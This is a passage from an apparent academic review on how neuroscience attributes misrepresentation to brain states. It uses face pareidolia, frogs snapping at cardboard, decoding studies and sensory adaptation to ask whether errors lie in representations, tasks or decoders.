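The model is only approximate, because people sometimes see faces where there are none and miss faces that are there. A model that included every failure due to noise, boredom or caffeine would be more accurate, but it would also be more complicated, and it would tell us little more about how people recognise faces so well, which is what we mainly want to explain. Scientists therefore set some responses aside. According to Richmond, calling a response a misrepresentation marks it as a deviation from the causal structure they are mainly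 trying to model. Mineralogists do something similar when they call a crystal imperfect because it doesn't fit the prototype for its kind.

Researchers can still study the responses they label as misrepresentation. Pareidolia, for example, is systematic, so it reveals something about how face perception works. Richmond thinks a good model should capture it even though we count it as misrepresentation.

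Richmond also considers a fake face that nobody could tell from a real one. On most theories of content, we have to decide whether someone who takes it for a face has misrepresented it. If they haven't, perhaps their state was about face-like objects all along, and then it seems to be correct about the socket too. Richmond thinks we should ask what we can learn about the causes of face perception from the response to the fake. If the response is an uninteresting deviation, we can dismiss it as a misrepresentation. If it involves processes we want to capture, we can call it correct or incorrect, whichever suits the model. So we could call the response to the fake correct and the response to the socket incorrect, without first finding a single content on which both verdicts hold.

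The comparison with crystals is limited because an imperfect crystal isn't wrong about anything. A neuron that fires slightly late also deviates from a model, but we wouldn't usually say that it misrepresents something. The response to the socket is different because the model relates visual features to the presence of a face, and even though no face was there, the brain entered the state that the model pairs with faces. So once researchers have chosen a model or a task, the state of the world still determines which responses are errors.

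That choice, Richmond argues, is no more arbitrary than others in science. We can ask how well a description of the task fits what we know about the organism's behaviour, how well the resulting model fits with models of other tasks and brain areas, and whether the model gains enough from its idealisations. Richmond's example is the hippocampus, whose activity correlates both with an animal's location and with the direction in which it intends to turn. But it correlates with the intended turn only because animals move to one side when they are about to turn. Location is therefore the better choice. (The study that Richmond cites is about the medial prefrontal cortex of rats, but the reasoning is the same.)

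This reasoning has the awkward result that the FFA represents face-like patterns and so does not misrepresent the socket. In the earlier example with 90 faces and 10 sockets, the FFA's state depended only on whether a face-like pattern was present. The pattern therefore explains away the correlation with faces, as location explained away the correlation with intended turns. It also requires less idealisation, because it leaves no deviations to set aside.

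Richmond can reach the opposite verdict only by giving more weight to how the FFA contributes to behaviour. Richmond does think that debates about what the FFA represents are really about which abilities it supports, and experiments can provide evidence about that. If researchers came to regard face recognition as a special case of expert discrimination, they would model the FFA differently and treat a different set of responses as aberrations. A response could then become a misrepresentation, or stop being one, without any change in the brain that produced it.

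### One state with several contents

The frog's state has several candidates for a single content. Hacohen and Vishne, in *Neural Representations Without Original Content*, start from cases in which neuroscientists attribute several contents to the same state at once. In their simplest example, the firing of two neurons depends on two features of the world, X and Y:

n₁ = ½X + ½Y

n₂ = ½X − ½Y

Let X be how red a display is and Y how strongly it moves to the right, each on some numerical scale. Suppose two neurons fire at rates n₁ and n₂, where n₁ + n₂ = X and n₁ − n₂ = Y. Both features can be calculated from the two rates together, but neither can be calculated from one rate alone. If the neurons fire at 10 and 4, the redness is 14 and the motion is 6.

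The state can also be right about one feature and wrong about the other. If the redness is actually 14 and the motion is 2, the neurons should fire at 8 and 6. If they fire at 10 and 4 instead, their sum gives the correct redness, but their difference gives the wrong motion.

Hacohen and Vishne's main evidence is an experiment that Mante and colleagues published in 2013. Two macaques watched red and green dots, some of which moved together to the left or right. A cue indicated whether the monkeys should report the main colour or the main direction of motion. Most of the recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of variables, such as colour, motion and the monkey's choice. But across the whole population, colour and motion corresponded to roughly perpendicular directions in the space of possible firing patterns. The same population state carried information about both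 on a single trial. The feature the monkeys were supposed to ignore also had a small effect on their choices.

Hacohen and Vishne argue that researchers' interests must play some part in giving such a state its contents:

1. To represent something is to represent only that thing. If a state represents red, it is wrong whenever it occurs without red. If it represents "red or moving left", it is correct for a green dot moving left. No state can have both of these contents in the same respect.
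2. The population state nevertheless represents both colour and motion. This is possible only if it represents colour relative to one factor and motion relative to another, as a person could be legally married to different people in two countries.
3. Natural facts can supply the two factors, for instance two biological functions. But nature supplies them together and doesn't pick out either one on its own.
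4. Researchers can pick out one of them by attending to it. Their focus is therefore part of what makes the state represent colour, or motion.

Step 3 is the weak point. Florence is north of Rome and south of Paris, and both hold whether or not anyone attends to one city and ignores the other. Similarly, the state could represent colour relative to one function and motion relative to another without anyone focusing on either. Hacohen and Vishne reply that there are still two functions even if both are natural, and that considering one without the other is already a choice. But this seems to show only that we choose which fact to talk about.

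A realist could also deny that one thing has two contents. Hacohen and Vishne treat the whole population as the representation because single neurons don't reveal either feature. But the sum of two firing rates is a different quantity from their difference, so we could say that the sum represents redness and the difference represents motion. Each would then have one content. The example shows that anyone who attributes error to a state has to specify which aspect of the state they mean, but it doesn't show that the attribution depends on researchers' interests.

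### Limits on what the brain can encode and decode

Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, defends realism against Egan's argument. As Heemskerk reconstructs it, the argument is that content belongs in the theory proper only if it meets two conditions. Scientists must use it to distinguish the states they posit, so that a change of content would be a change in the system itself, and a natural relation, rather than the researcher's convenience, must determine it. Heemskerk accepts both conditions and argues that content meets them in a study of face recognition in macaques.

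Chang and Tsao (2017) marked landmarks by hand on 200 photographs of faces, then described each face with 50 numbers. Half were for its shape, such as the height of the eyes, and half were for its appearance apart from shape, such as the texture of the skin. Each cell they recorded from had a preferred direction in this 50-dimensional space, which is also a list of 50 numbers. The cell's response depended on the dot product of the two lists, which is the sum of the face's numbers weighted by the cell's numbers.

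Suppose, for simplicity, that a face has only two values, 3 for shape and 5 for appearance. A cell with direction (1, 0) computes 3 × 1 + 5 × 0 = 3, and a cell with direction (0, 1) computes 3 × 0 + 5 × 1 = 5. Both cells compute a dot product, but the first responds only to shape and the second only to appearance. Chang and Tsao found mostly shape cells in one pair of face-selective regions and mostly appearance cells in another region, though both places had some of each kind. Heemskerk concludes that neither the mathematical function nor the location distinguishes the two kinds of cell, and that Chang and Tsao distinguish them by content.

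Egan could reply that the functions do differ, because taking a dot product with (1, 0) is not the same as taking one with (0, 1). Heemskerk anticipates this and answers that no mathematical principle determines those numbers, which come from how the cell responds to features of real faces. That is true, but Egan's theory proper already contains an ecological component, which includes facts about what cells respond to. Both agree that the explanation needs these facts, so the case refutes Egan only if those facts amount to content.

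Heemskerk thinks they do because content is much narrower than covariation. Faces covary with hands, for example, but hands play no part in recognising faces. The system's inputs narrow the candidates by limiting what it can encode, and the processes that use its states narrow them by limiting what it can decode.

Heemskerk illustrates both limits with "grue", a term philosophers invented for things that are either green and seen before 2040 or blue and seen after 2040. Until 2040, a state that covaries with green also covaries with grue. But a grue detector would need a clock to switch from detecting green to detecting blue, so if the visual system has no such clock, the state can't represent grue.

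The other limit applies even when a neuron's firing distinguishes the colours. Suppose a neuron fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue. A researcher with a clock could use it to detect grue by watching whether the rate for a patch jumps from 50 to 100 as 2040 begins. But if the neurons downstream treat any rate above 50 as 50, the brain can't detect grue even though the researcher can, so Heemskerk excludes grue from the content.

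But the same limit also excludes green as the content. The downstream neurons receive 50 for green and, in effect, 50 for blue, so the most specific colour content they could decode is "green or blue". A state with that content is correct when the patch is blue. In this example, then, the limit replaces an absurd content with a disjunctive one, and the state cannot misrepresent blue as green.

This is a general problem for using such limits to explain error. The limits rule out contents that depend on distinctions the system can't make. But to misrepresent a socket as a face, a state must have a content that distinguishes faces from sockets and still occur in response to a socket. If the visual system and everything downstream treated the two alike, Heemskerk's limits would favour "face-like thing" over "face", and the response to the socket would be correct. Heemskerk says something similar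 about toads. Flies may make a toad more likely to be fed, but if the toad can decode only little black dots, its state doesn't represent flies. Snapping at a pellet is then not an error either.

The limits still allow another kind of mistake, in which a system that can make a distinction fails to make it on a particular occasion. If noise makes a shape cell respond to a face with a shape value of 3 as it normally would to a value of 4, the cell misrepresents the shape. Heemskerk doesn't develop an account of error, but this seems a natural addition. It requires separating what the system can do from what it does on a given occasion, so it may face the same difficulties as the appeal to normal conditions. It also depends on how the brain decodes these cells. Chang and Tsao showed that researchers can reconstruct a face from about 200 cells with a linear decoder, but as Heemskerk acknowledges,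 it is still a hypothesis that the brain does the same.

The realist and the deflationist agree about pareidolia. Heemskerk allows content into the theory only if scientists have defined it precisely enough to test. Chang and Tsao defined shape this precisely, but not "face", so Heemskerk concedes that describing their cells as representing faces is merely a gloss. A cell that responds to the spacing of a socket's holes as it would to the spacing of two eyes may be signalling that spacing correctly, and its response is an error only if we describe it as being about a face.

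Heemskerk speculates that the only representation with the ordinary content "face" may be our ordinary concept of a face. If so, the mistake about the socket would be in the judgement that a face is there. People who see the face but know that it is a socket don't make that judgement.

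## Whether the organism itself can fix the task

Richmond's criteria help researchers choose a task for a brain state. If the organism had a task of its own, researchers could discover it rather than choose one, and they could be wrong about it. There is a case against the idea that the organism has its own task.

1. A state F occurs in an organism when something with feature B, but without feature A, is in front of it.
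2. Under one description of the organism's task, F serves the task by carrying information about A. F is then an error.
3. Under another description, F serves the task by carrying information about B. F is then correct.
4. The organism, its surroundings and the causes of F are the same under both descriptions.
5. So unless some fact about the organism or its surroundings favours one of the descriptions, nothing about them makes F an error.

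We can call this the redescription objection. Even if it holds, F is still an error relative to the first task and correct relative to the second. But someone who says that an animal made a mistake usually means more than that it failed at a task an observer had in mind. Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, cites Dretske's similar remark that if a system has no determinate function, we can always excuse its errors by changing what it is supposed to indicate.

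Baker and colleagues accept much of this for Level 2. At that level, two researchers who disagree about an organism's goals have compatible accounts of what its brain represents, even if they seem to disagree, because they are merely framing the task differently. Their task descriptions may not even conflict, since solving a maze may be a special case of finding food, which may be a special case of staying alive.

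### The frog

Philosophers usually illustrate the problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs hunted cardboard cutouts just as they hunt worms, although the cutouts shared only the worms' general shape and movement. When cardboard triggers the frog's visual state, that state is in error if the frog's task is to get food, but correct if the task is to catch small moving things.

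These studies suggest that the frog's hunting relies only on features that worms and cutouts share, though Baker and colleagues add that this would not follow if unnatural objects engaged a different mechanism. But we can know which features the frog relies on without knowing its task. A frog that uses shape and movement as signs of food will snap at cardboard, and so will a frog that is only trying to catch things with that shape and movement. Tracing the effects of the neural state doesn't identify the task either. Researchers have known for decades that the frog's optic tectum, a brain region, responds to moving dark spots and controls the capture of prey, but they still disagree about what its activity represents.

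Neander and Millikan both appeal to the frog's biological functions, but they disagree about whether the frog misrepresents the cardboard. For Neander, content depends on what the visual system has the function of responding to. Whether an object is nutritious makes no difference to the light that reaches the frog's eye, so the state represents something small, dark and moving, and it is correct. For Millikan, content depends on what the processes that use the state need in order to succeed. Snapping and digesting do a frog no good unless there is food, so the state represents food, and it is false. A supporter of Millikan can add that food nourished the frog's ancestors, while small dark shapes only made it likely that food was there.

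Both arguments rely on true claims about the same history. Evolution favoured frogs whose eyes responded to small dark moving things, and it favoured them because they got food. This history rules out many tasks, such as finding cardboard, but we need a theory of content to choose between the two that remain. *How Frogs See the World* proposes to test such theories by whether the contents they assign fit our best scientific explanations of animal behaviour rather than our intuitions. That is a better test, but more than one theory may pass it, because an explanation of how the frog's eye works and an explanation of how the frog survives can support different contents, as Egan argued.

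The dispute continues. Millikan (2024) returns to it in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, and Withrington (2024) proposes a "causal-behavioral" version of teleosemantics in *Frogs recognize prey*. Artiga argues in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* that none of the earlier accounts solves the problem, and offers a different account.

### Does it matter which description we choose?

In *Situated Neural Representations*, Piccinini (2022) argues that philosophers have asked for too much precision. Basic neural representations guide behaviour and don't need content as exact as a sentence's. If "fly", "food" and "small dark moving thing" pick out the same objects in the frog's ecological niche, it doesn't matter which label we use. On Piccinini's view, only language requires more definite content.

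Suppose a frog snaps 1,000 times in a summer, and every small dark thing that moves past it is an edible insect. The two descriptions of its task then classify all 1,000 snaps the same way. Under both, the state is also wrong if a random burst of activity makes the frog snap at empty air. Piccinini's reply is fully adequate for this frog. But if 30 of the 1,000 objects were bits of bark in the wind, the labels would no longer pick out the same objects, and the descriptions would classify exactly those 30 snaps differently. So the indeterminacy is harmless only if the descriptions give the same result for everything in the organism's niche, and the contested errors are the cases where they don't.

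Cardboard cutouts aren't part of a frog's niche, so Piccinini could decline to give a verdict on them. This is harder to do for pareidolia, because people now live among sockets and presumably used to live among face-like rocks and tree trunks. So "face" and "face-like pattern" have probably never picked out the same things for human beings.

Piccinini has a separate account of misrepresentation that does better here. A state misrepresents when it leads to worse predictions about how the object will behave and appear, under various possible conditions, than another representation available to the system. For example, if a horse activates someone's "cow" representation on a dark night, that representation leads to the predictions that the animal will look more like a cow as the person approaches and that it will moo. The person's "horse" representation would have led to better predictions.

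Because the conditions need only be possible, Piccinini's account covers a person who glances at a socket, sees a face and walks on. Pesonen's account had trouble with this case because the person never forms an expectation that fails. On Piccinini's account, the "face" state is wrong because it would have predicted blinking or speech, and the person's "socket" state would have done better. The account doesn't cover systems that lack a better alternative. A frog with one state for everything small, dark and moving can't misrepresent cardboard, whatever happens when it eats it. Piccinini accepts a similar result for jade, which is two minerals. Nobody knew this before modern chemistry, and Piccinini holds that "jade" then meant something that could be either. By the same reasoning, the frog's state would be about flies or cardboard. The theory can accept that disjunction, but it means the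 frog makes no error when it takes cardboard for food.

### Errors that the organism can detect

Fodor compared frogs with Shakespeare's Macbeth, who is startled by a dagger that isn't there. Macbeth can recover from his mistakes, but Fodor thought a frog would go on snapping at pellets forever. Bielecka and Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, note that Fodor did little to develop this idea, and that Mark Bickhard later made detecting error a requirement for any naturalistic theory of representation. On Bickhard's account, an organism detects an error when an action doesn't turn out as it anticipated, so the standard for error is the organism's own.

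If the organism itself could fix the task, we could test our choice of task. Suppose one frog swallows cardboard and carries on as before, while another spits it out and ignores cardboard from then on. The second frog registered a failure, which makes little sense if its task was only to catch small moving things.

Bielecka and Miłkowski don't count every response to a discrepancy as the detection of an error. The Watt governor keeps a steam engine at a steady speed by adjusting a valve whenever the speed changes. It can't check whether its own measurement is accurate, so they deny that it represents the speed. A controller that compared two independent speed indicators could make such a check. They also exclude organisms that merely follow a chemical gradient. Many trained artificial networks don't qualify either, because they no longer change while in use and often have no mechanism for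 detecting discrepancies. By this standard, a finished image classifier that labels a socket "face" may not misrepresent anything, although people would ordinarily call its answer wrong.

The organism needn't be aware of the error. Bielecka and Miłkowski cite experiments in which people adjusted their actions to masked signals they didn't consciously see. So a region such as the FFA could take part in correcting errors without the person knowing. Wardle and colleagues observed a response change from face-like to object-like, which is a possible example. But the change doesn't show that the brain detected a mistake, since the later response may reflect slower processing of the same picture.

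Perceptual illusions are awkward for this reply. A straight stick looks bent in water even to someone who knows it is straight. Bielecka and Miłkowski use the example to distinguish illusions from the errors they are interested in, which people can correct. Pareidolia resembles the stick, because people still see the face after they recognise the socket. They have corrected their belief, but it is unclear whether anything has corrected the visual state, or whether that state was ever subject to the standard the belief failed to meet.

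A more general difficulty is that an organism registers failures through further internal states, and we can redescribe what those states detect. A frog that spits out cardboard may be reacting to its taste, so its task could be "get food" or "get things that taste like food". Flavoured cardboard would satisfy the second description but not the first. A sensor in the stomach would detect the flavoured cardboard as a failure, but not a substance with the right chemistry and no nutritional value. Each additional check rules out descriptions on which a registered failure would count as a success, but it is hard to see how any finite number of checks could leave only one description.

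Being wrong is different from registering an error. Someone who mistakes a coat for a person and leaves the room never finds out, and someone who correctly identifies a duck may wrongly decide it is a decoy because it doesn't quack. The account needs to cover what the organism would eventually get right, not only what it happens to notice.

### Where learning would lead

Buckner's theory is designed to let the organism itself fix the task. Unlike teleosemantics, which bases a state's content on the past, it bases content on where learning is taking the state. The definition concerns a representation N that currently responds to a set of features in an environment E. N's content is the property that properly functioning error-correction would most likely revise N to indicate better in E, if it revised N at all.

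Buckner's daughter, aged three, saw a tiger at the zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been able to tell cats from tigers, so her past doesn't seem to show that her representation meant "cat" rather than "cat or tiger". But like most children, she was going to learn the difference, and her representation was on its way to responding only to cats. On Buckner's theory, it was therefore already about cats, and she was mistaken about the tiger.

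The learner doesn't need to know what its revisions are leading to. Buckner illustrates this with Gluck and Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that predicts its own next input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. A learner that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these don't appear, it gives more weight to quacking and less to the features that decoys share with ducks. The network has to separate patterns that lead to different outcomes, and since it has fewer internal units than inputs, it also has to merge patterns that lead to the same outcome. Over many revisions it tends to settle on groups of features that reliably occur together, which for simple animals are often natural kinds. A single revision can be a mistake, such as one made after meeting a silent duck, but it will tend to cause further prediction errors and so won't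 last.

The theory suggests experiments. Researchers had long disagreed about whether some animals represent what a competitor can see or only the direction of its gaze. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to find food that an experimenter was hiding. Later the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker behind it played the sounds of another raven. They had never hidden food near a peephole before, and there was no competitor whose gaze they could follow, but they behaved as they did when another raven was watching. Buckner concludes that their representation was about seeing all along, because they could extend it to a new sign of being seen. Not every sceptic agrees, but this kind of test, unlike the cardboard studies, can provide evidence for or against a proposed content.

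Buckner concedes that if frogs can't change their behaviour after repeated evidence that pellets aren't flies, they don't have contents of this kind, and neither do Dretske's magnetic bacteria. Buckner allows that they may have simpler contents that come from natural selection or basic conditioning, but the redescription objection applies to those as strongly as before. The verdict depends on what the animal can learn, so a toad that learned to refuse bees after a sting would have a better claim to representing prey than Fodor's frog.

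Buckner's theory assigns contents to representations of the whole animal, so it doesn't strictly apply to the FFA, which is one region of the visual cortex. If we extended it to the FFA, we would have to ask whether learning tends to stop the region from responding to sockets. Adults have seen thousands of sockets, and some still look like faces. Buckner's slogan, "fool me indefinitely, shame on my contents", then suggests the unwelcome conclusion that the visual state is about face-like patterns and is correct. The person's concept of a face would still be about faces, since people readily withdraw the judgement that a socket is one. This view is close to Heemskerk's suggestion that the mistake lies in the judgement.

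Two parts of the definition also revive the redescription objection. The theory refers to properly functioning learning, so it needs some account of what the learning mechanism is for. It also makes content depend on the environment in which future learning would take place. Two children with identical brains could call the same tiger a kitty, but if one were about to move to a place with many tigers and no cats, learning might change their representations in different ways. Buckner accepts that such a representation could come to be about tigers, or split in two, and treats which outcome is most likely as a matter of fact. But there is such a fact only once we have decided how much of the child's future surroundings counts as the environment.

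### What face-selective neurons are tuned to

One could try to infer the task from the neurons themselves, without these theories. If they responded to features found only in faces, that would be some evidence that they are for finding faces. Vinken, Prince and colleagues (2023), in *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, recorded from neurons in and around the face-selective patches of the macaque visual cortex while the monkeys viewed hundreds of objects as well as faces. A neuron's responses to the objects alone predicted how strongly it preferred faces. Colour and simple shape didn't explain this relation. Features from artificial networks trained to classify objects in general did, and better than features from networks trained to classify faces. Vinken and colleagues conclude that the neurons are tuned to directions in a general space of object features, and that faces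 happen to lie far along those directions.

The result counts against the idea that face cells detect something unique to faces, but it doesn't show that their task has nothing to do with faces. A metal detector responds to metal in general, but a team clearing landmines uses it to find mines, so for them a bottle top causes a false alarm. The study describes how these neurons distinguish faces from other things, and the same mechanism could serve several tasks.

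Artificial networks have an advantage here, because their designers choose the training task. In *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks optimized for face and object recognition*, Gupta and Dobs (2025) trained networks on different combinations of four tasks: identifying faces, detecting faces, categorising objects and detecting objects. They compared the networks' internal states with MEG recordings of people looking at faces, illusory faces and matched objects. Networks whose training included categorising objects resembled the recordings more closely than the others did. Only a network trained both to identify faces and to categorise objects relied on face-like features, such as "eyes", when it classified the illusory faces as faces.

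Hamilton, Stent and colleagues (2024), in *Seeing Faces in Things*, tested a face detector on 5,000 pictures of illusory faces. The detector, trained on human faces, found far fewer of them than people do. Training it on animal faces as well closed part of the gap, so human pareidolia may partly reflect a need to notice animals too.

These experiments show which tasks are enough to produce something like human pareidolia. That makes it risky to infer from pareidolia that the task is "identify other humans", since a system that looks for people and animals, or sorts objects of all kinds, might respond in much the same way. But treating a socket as a face is an error under all three tasks, because a socket is neither a person nor an animal, and a system for sorting objects should classify it as a socket. It would be correct only under a task such as "find face-like patterns", which none of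 the networks had.

But the experiments can't show that the brain has any of these tasks. Different training can lead to similar internal states, and nobody trained the brain with labelled pictures. Even in a network, the training task may not determine which responses are errors. If a network has learned only to name people in photographs, it will give somebody's name to a photograph of a socket. We can say that the name is wrong, but the training provided no right answer for a socket.

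### When the task changes

So far only the description has changed, but sometimes the organism changes too. Baker and colleagues give the example of the visual word form area, a region of the human visual cortex that is important for reading. Writing is too recent for the region to have evolved for it. The region may have evolved to represent faces and objects, and learning to read may then have "recycled" it for text. Engineers similarly take a network trained for one task and train it further on another. Baker and colleagues don't regard such reuse as misuse or misrepresentation in itself, but they accept that it can blur the line between representation and misrepresentation, or move it over time.

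Suppose two twigs lie across each other in an X. In a child who can't read, a brain region responds correctly to the crossing lines. A few years later, the same twigs produce a response that typically leads the child to recognise a letter. Nobody wrote a letter there, so the response could now count as an error, even if the activity is much the same as before.

The theories disagree about when the change happens. If function depends on evolutionary history alone, it hasn't happened yet, and every act of reading uses the region for something other than its function. If learning can create functions, as Dretske and Shea allow, the change happens while the child is learning to read. An account based on error detection would put it when the child begins to notice misread letters, for instance because a word makes no sense. Buckner's theory, if we extended it to a single region, might put it earlier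 still. In a society where nearly every child learns to read, it is very likely, perhaps even before a child has paid attention to a letter, that learning will revise some of the region's responses to indicate letters. Buckner can avoid the most extreme version of this, because his theory requires a representation to already have enough of the right features to be on course for its eventual content. Even so, there may be no exact day on which responding to twigs becomes a mistake.

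Reuse nevertheless differs from redescribing the frog. Nothing about the frog changes when we switch from "get food" to "catch small moving things", whereas the region's activity gains new effects on what a child says, does and goes on to learn when the child learns to read. An observer who still described the region as serving only to recognise objects would be missing a fact about the child.

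## Whether the fault lies in the representation or in its decoder

Even when an organism's task is agreed, failure at the task doesn't show which part of the brain went wrong. This problem is greatest for the format-relative account, which judges a state by how a limited decoder reads it. In the earlier example, a neuron fired at 20 spikes per second for plain objects, 40 for faces and 60 for sockets, and a decoder with one threshold mistook the sockets for faces. A natural objection is that the error lies in the decoder rather than the neuron's state, just as a thermometer doesn't misrepresent the temperature when someone reads its Fahrenheit scale as Celsius.

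Taken to its limit, the objection would mean that almost no state is at fault. The retina's output contains enough information to identify most of what we look at, so almost every failure to recognise something in good light would be the fault of a later stage. If we instead judge each state by the decoder that receives it, no decoder can be at fault, because anything it gets wrong counts as misrepresented by the state. To divide the fault between a state and its decoder, we need some standard for what the decoder should have been able to do.

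### Tracing an error back to a state

Baker and colleagues' answer at Level 3 is to start from an observed mistake and look for the state that caused it. When a human or robot hand closes on empty space, some internal state presumably had the effect it would have had with an object within reach, and that state is the misrepresentation. The decoder here is the system's own, so researchers don't have to assume a linear one. They also identify a particular state as wrong on a particular occasion, whereas Level 2 describes kinds of error that could occur.

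Baker and colleagues describe another kind of misrepresentation, which they call "misuse". It occurs when a state contains relevant information in a good format, but the rest of the system extracts that information or acts on it wrongly. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses. They argue that the visual system preserves information about an object's location fairly well, and that the problem is how that information leads to a reach.

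This diagnosis isn't obviously right. When the wearer's hand closes on thin air, Baker and colleagues' test suggests that the visual state is the misrepresentation, because that state makes the arm move as it should if the object were on the left. The two tests therefore disagree about whether the state is faulty or a good state is being used badly.

In the numerical version of the example, the wearer found the object one time in ten. If the wearer's arm reached right for pattern A and left for pattern B, the wearer would find it nine times in ten, with the visual states unchanged. This suggests that the motor system misuses those states. But suppose we could send the wearer's visual states to someone else's motor system. That person would miss too, since everyone's arm reaches left for pattern A. And if we sent an ordinary viewer's states to the wearer's motor system, the wearer would reach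 correctly. By this comparison, the wearer's readout is normal and the wearer's visual states don't fit it.

The glasses changed how the states relate to the world without damaging the states or the readout, and we could restore the match by changing either one. "Misuse" would better describe someone who had worn the glasses for months and still reached the wrong way, because by then we might expect the motor system to have adjusted.

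### What a laboratory can decode and what the brain uses

To apply the third-level account, researchers have to know how the brain reads its own states, but they usually have a decoder of their own instead. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, criticise the inference from what such a decoder can read to what the brain itself reads. The principle they call the "decoder's dictum" is that if researchers can decode information from a pattern of neural activity, they have strong evidence that the pattern represents that information.

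Ritchie and colleagues trace the dictum to the assumption that a linear decoder approximates the brain's own decoder. Like Ivanova and colleagues, they reply that a linear decoder may rely on a signal the brain doesn't use. The decoder uses any combination of measurements that separates the experimental conditions, and researchers seldom know which combination it found.

Most cells in the visual area V5/MT+ encode the direction of motion, whereas fewer than half of those in the primary visual cortex (V1) are sensitive to motion. Yet Ritchie and colleagues cite an fMRI study by Seymour and colleagues in which a decoder was 86% accurate with data from V1 and only 65% accurate with data from V5/MT+. The difference seems to come from a directional bias in the overall response of early visual areas, which has little to do with how their cells encode motion. If each of the decoder's mistakes counted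 as a misrepresentation, V5/MT+ would misrepresent motion two and a half times as often as V1, despite specialising in it.

Even when a decoder fails completely, the representation may not be at fault. Dubois and colleagues compared fMRI decoding with recordings from single cells in the face-selective areas of macaques. In the areas furthest forward, the single cells strongly distinguished different individuals' faces, but the fMRI decoder couldn't tell them apart. The decoder failed because the fMRI measurement was too coarse, not because the monkeys' brains had confused the faces.

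In *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, de-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) contrast the "experimenter-as-receiver" with the "cortex-as-receiver". Successful decoding reveals potential information, which the experimenter can use. It becomes actual information only if the rest of the brain uses it. One way to test this is to check whether the decoder succeeds on the same trials as the participant.

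In a 2007 study, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned people who were discriminating between categories of shape, and compared correct trials with incorrect ones. According to Ritchie and colleagues, activity in the early visual areas that map the visual field indicated the category whether or not the participant answered correctly, but activity in the lateral occipital complex (LOC), a later region that responds to objects, indicated it only on correct trials.

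On the error trials, information about the shape was present in the cortex, but the decoder could not detect it in the LOC. This helps locate the failure but doesn't show that the LOC misrepresented the shape. If it had, the LOC would have shown a pattern typical of the wrong category, and the decoder would have chosen that category more often than chance. Chance performance is consistent with a weak or irregular pattern followed by a guess.

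The relevant region may also depend on the judgement. Williams and colleagues found the link with correct answers in the rear part of the LOC but not further forward. Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008) compared activity with how similar shapes looked to people in *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, and found the reverse. They suggest that the brain may handle broad categories and fine similarities in different places.

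Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson (2018), in *Finding decodable information that can be read out in behaviour*, looked for usable signals across much of the brain. They used two fMRI datasets, each from 15 people, who viewed 92 pictures of objects in one experiment and 118 in the other while doing an unrelated task. For each small cluster of voxels, they trained a linear classifier to separate two categories, such as animate and inanimate things. If the brain uses a boundary similar to the classifier's to decide, people should classify a picture faster the farther its pattern lies from that boundary. Grootswagers and colleagues therefore correlated the distances with the reaction times of other volunteers, 50 for each pair of categories, who sorted the same pictures online.

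| Categories | Voxels with decodable information | Voxels where distance predicted reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Animate or inanimate, first data set | 11,745 | 6,410 for animate things, none for inanimate |
| Animate or inanimate, second data set | 8,824 | 2,015 for animate things, none for inanimate |
| Face or body | 10,661 | 226 for faces, none for bodies |
| Human or animal | 4,863 | None for either |

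Decodable information was thus much more widespread than information with a detectable link to behaviour. In the second data set, for example, the classifier distinguished animate from inanimate things using prefrontal activity, but the distances there didn't predict reaction times.

Grootswagers and colleagues allow that the brain may still use the remaining voxels, either by combining signals over larger areas or for another task. A correlation doesn't prove that the brain uses a signal, and they say that only causal experiments could settle this. Ritchie and colleagues support this caution by pointing out that activity in V1 can predict whether someone sees a visual illusion, even though later areas may have to transform the information before anything can act on it.

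The evidence about misrepresentation is also less direct, because Grootswagers and colleagues measured how fast people responded, not which pictures they got wrong. If the pictures whose patterns fell on the wrong side of the boundary were also the ones that people misclassified, we would have some reason to think that the laboratory decoder and the brain make the same mistakes. Without such evidence, Heemskerk's appeal to what the brain can decode remains a hypothesis about any particular state.

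### Neurons that adapt and a decoder that does not

Adaptation can change the relation between a neural state and the world. After someone watches motion in one direction for a while, the neurons that prefer that direction respond less, and a slightly different direction looks further from it than it really is. Seriès, Stocker and Simoncelli (2009) model such effects in *Is the Homunculus "Aware" of Sensory Adaptation?* The homunculus is whatever decodes the neurons' responses. An "aware" decoder takes the change in the neurons into account, while an "unaware" one goes on interpreting those responses as it did before the neurons adapted.

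A small example shows how an unaware decoder produces the illusion. Let s be a direction of motion between 0 and 40 degrees. Before adaptation, one neuron fires at an average rate of 40 − s and another at s. If their spike counts vary independently in the standard way (a Poisson distribution), then the most likely direction, given rates n₁ and n₂, is

estimate = 40 × n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

For a direction of 10 degrees the rates are 30 and 10, and the estimate is 10 degrees. If the person has been watching motion at 0 degrees, and this has halved the first neuron's response, the rates for 10 degrees become 15 and 10. The same formula then gives 16 degrees, which is 6 degrees too far from the direction the person adapted to. A decoder that doubled n₁ before applying the formula would still give 10.

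Seriès and colleagues simulated adaptation to contrast and to direction of motion as a change of this kind in the neurons' responsiveness. In both cases, an unaware decoder that chose the most likely stimulus made predictions consistent with people's judgements. In their model, the biases result from what they call the decoder's "temporary sub-optimality". They also prove that no decoder can distinguish stimuli more finely than a limit set by the neurons' Fisher information, which measures how sharply their responses change with the stimulus. Bias has no such limit and can range from zero to substantial depending on the decoder. They acknowledge that their results don't uniquely identify the source of the bias. *An Adaptation-Induced Repulsion Illusion in Tactile Spatial Perception* (2017) also assumes an unaware decoder to explain why touches feel displaced after prolonged stimulation of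 the skin.

Whether the state or the decoder is at fault in the example depends on which of the neurons' codes is applied. Under the code they used before adaptation, rates of 15 and 10 mean 16 degrees, so the state is false. Under the code they use afterwards, the same rates mean 10 degrees, so the state is true and the decoder is out of date. Seriès and colleagues put the fault in the decoder, even though adaptation changed the neurons' code and not the decoder.

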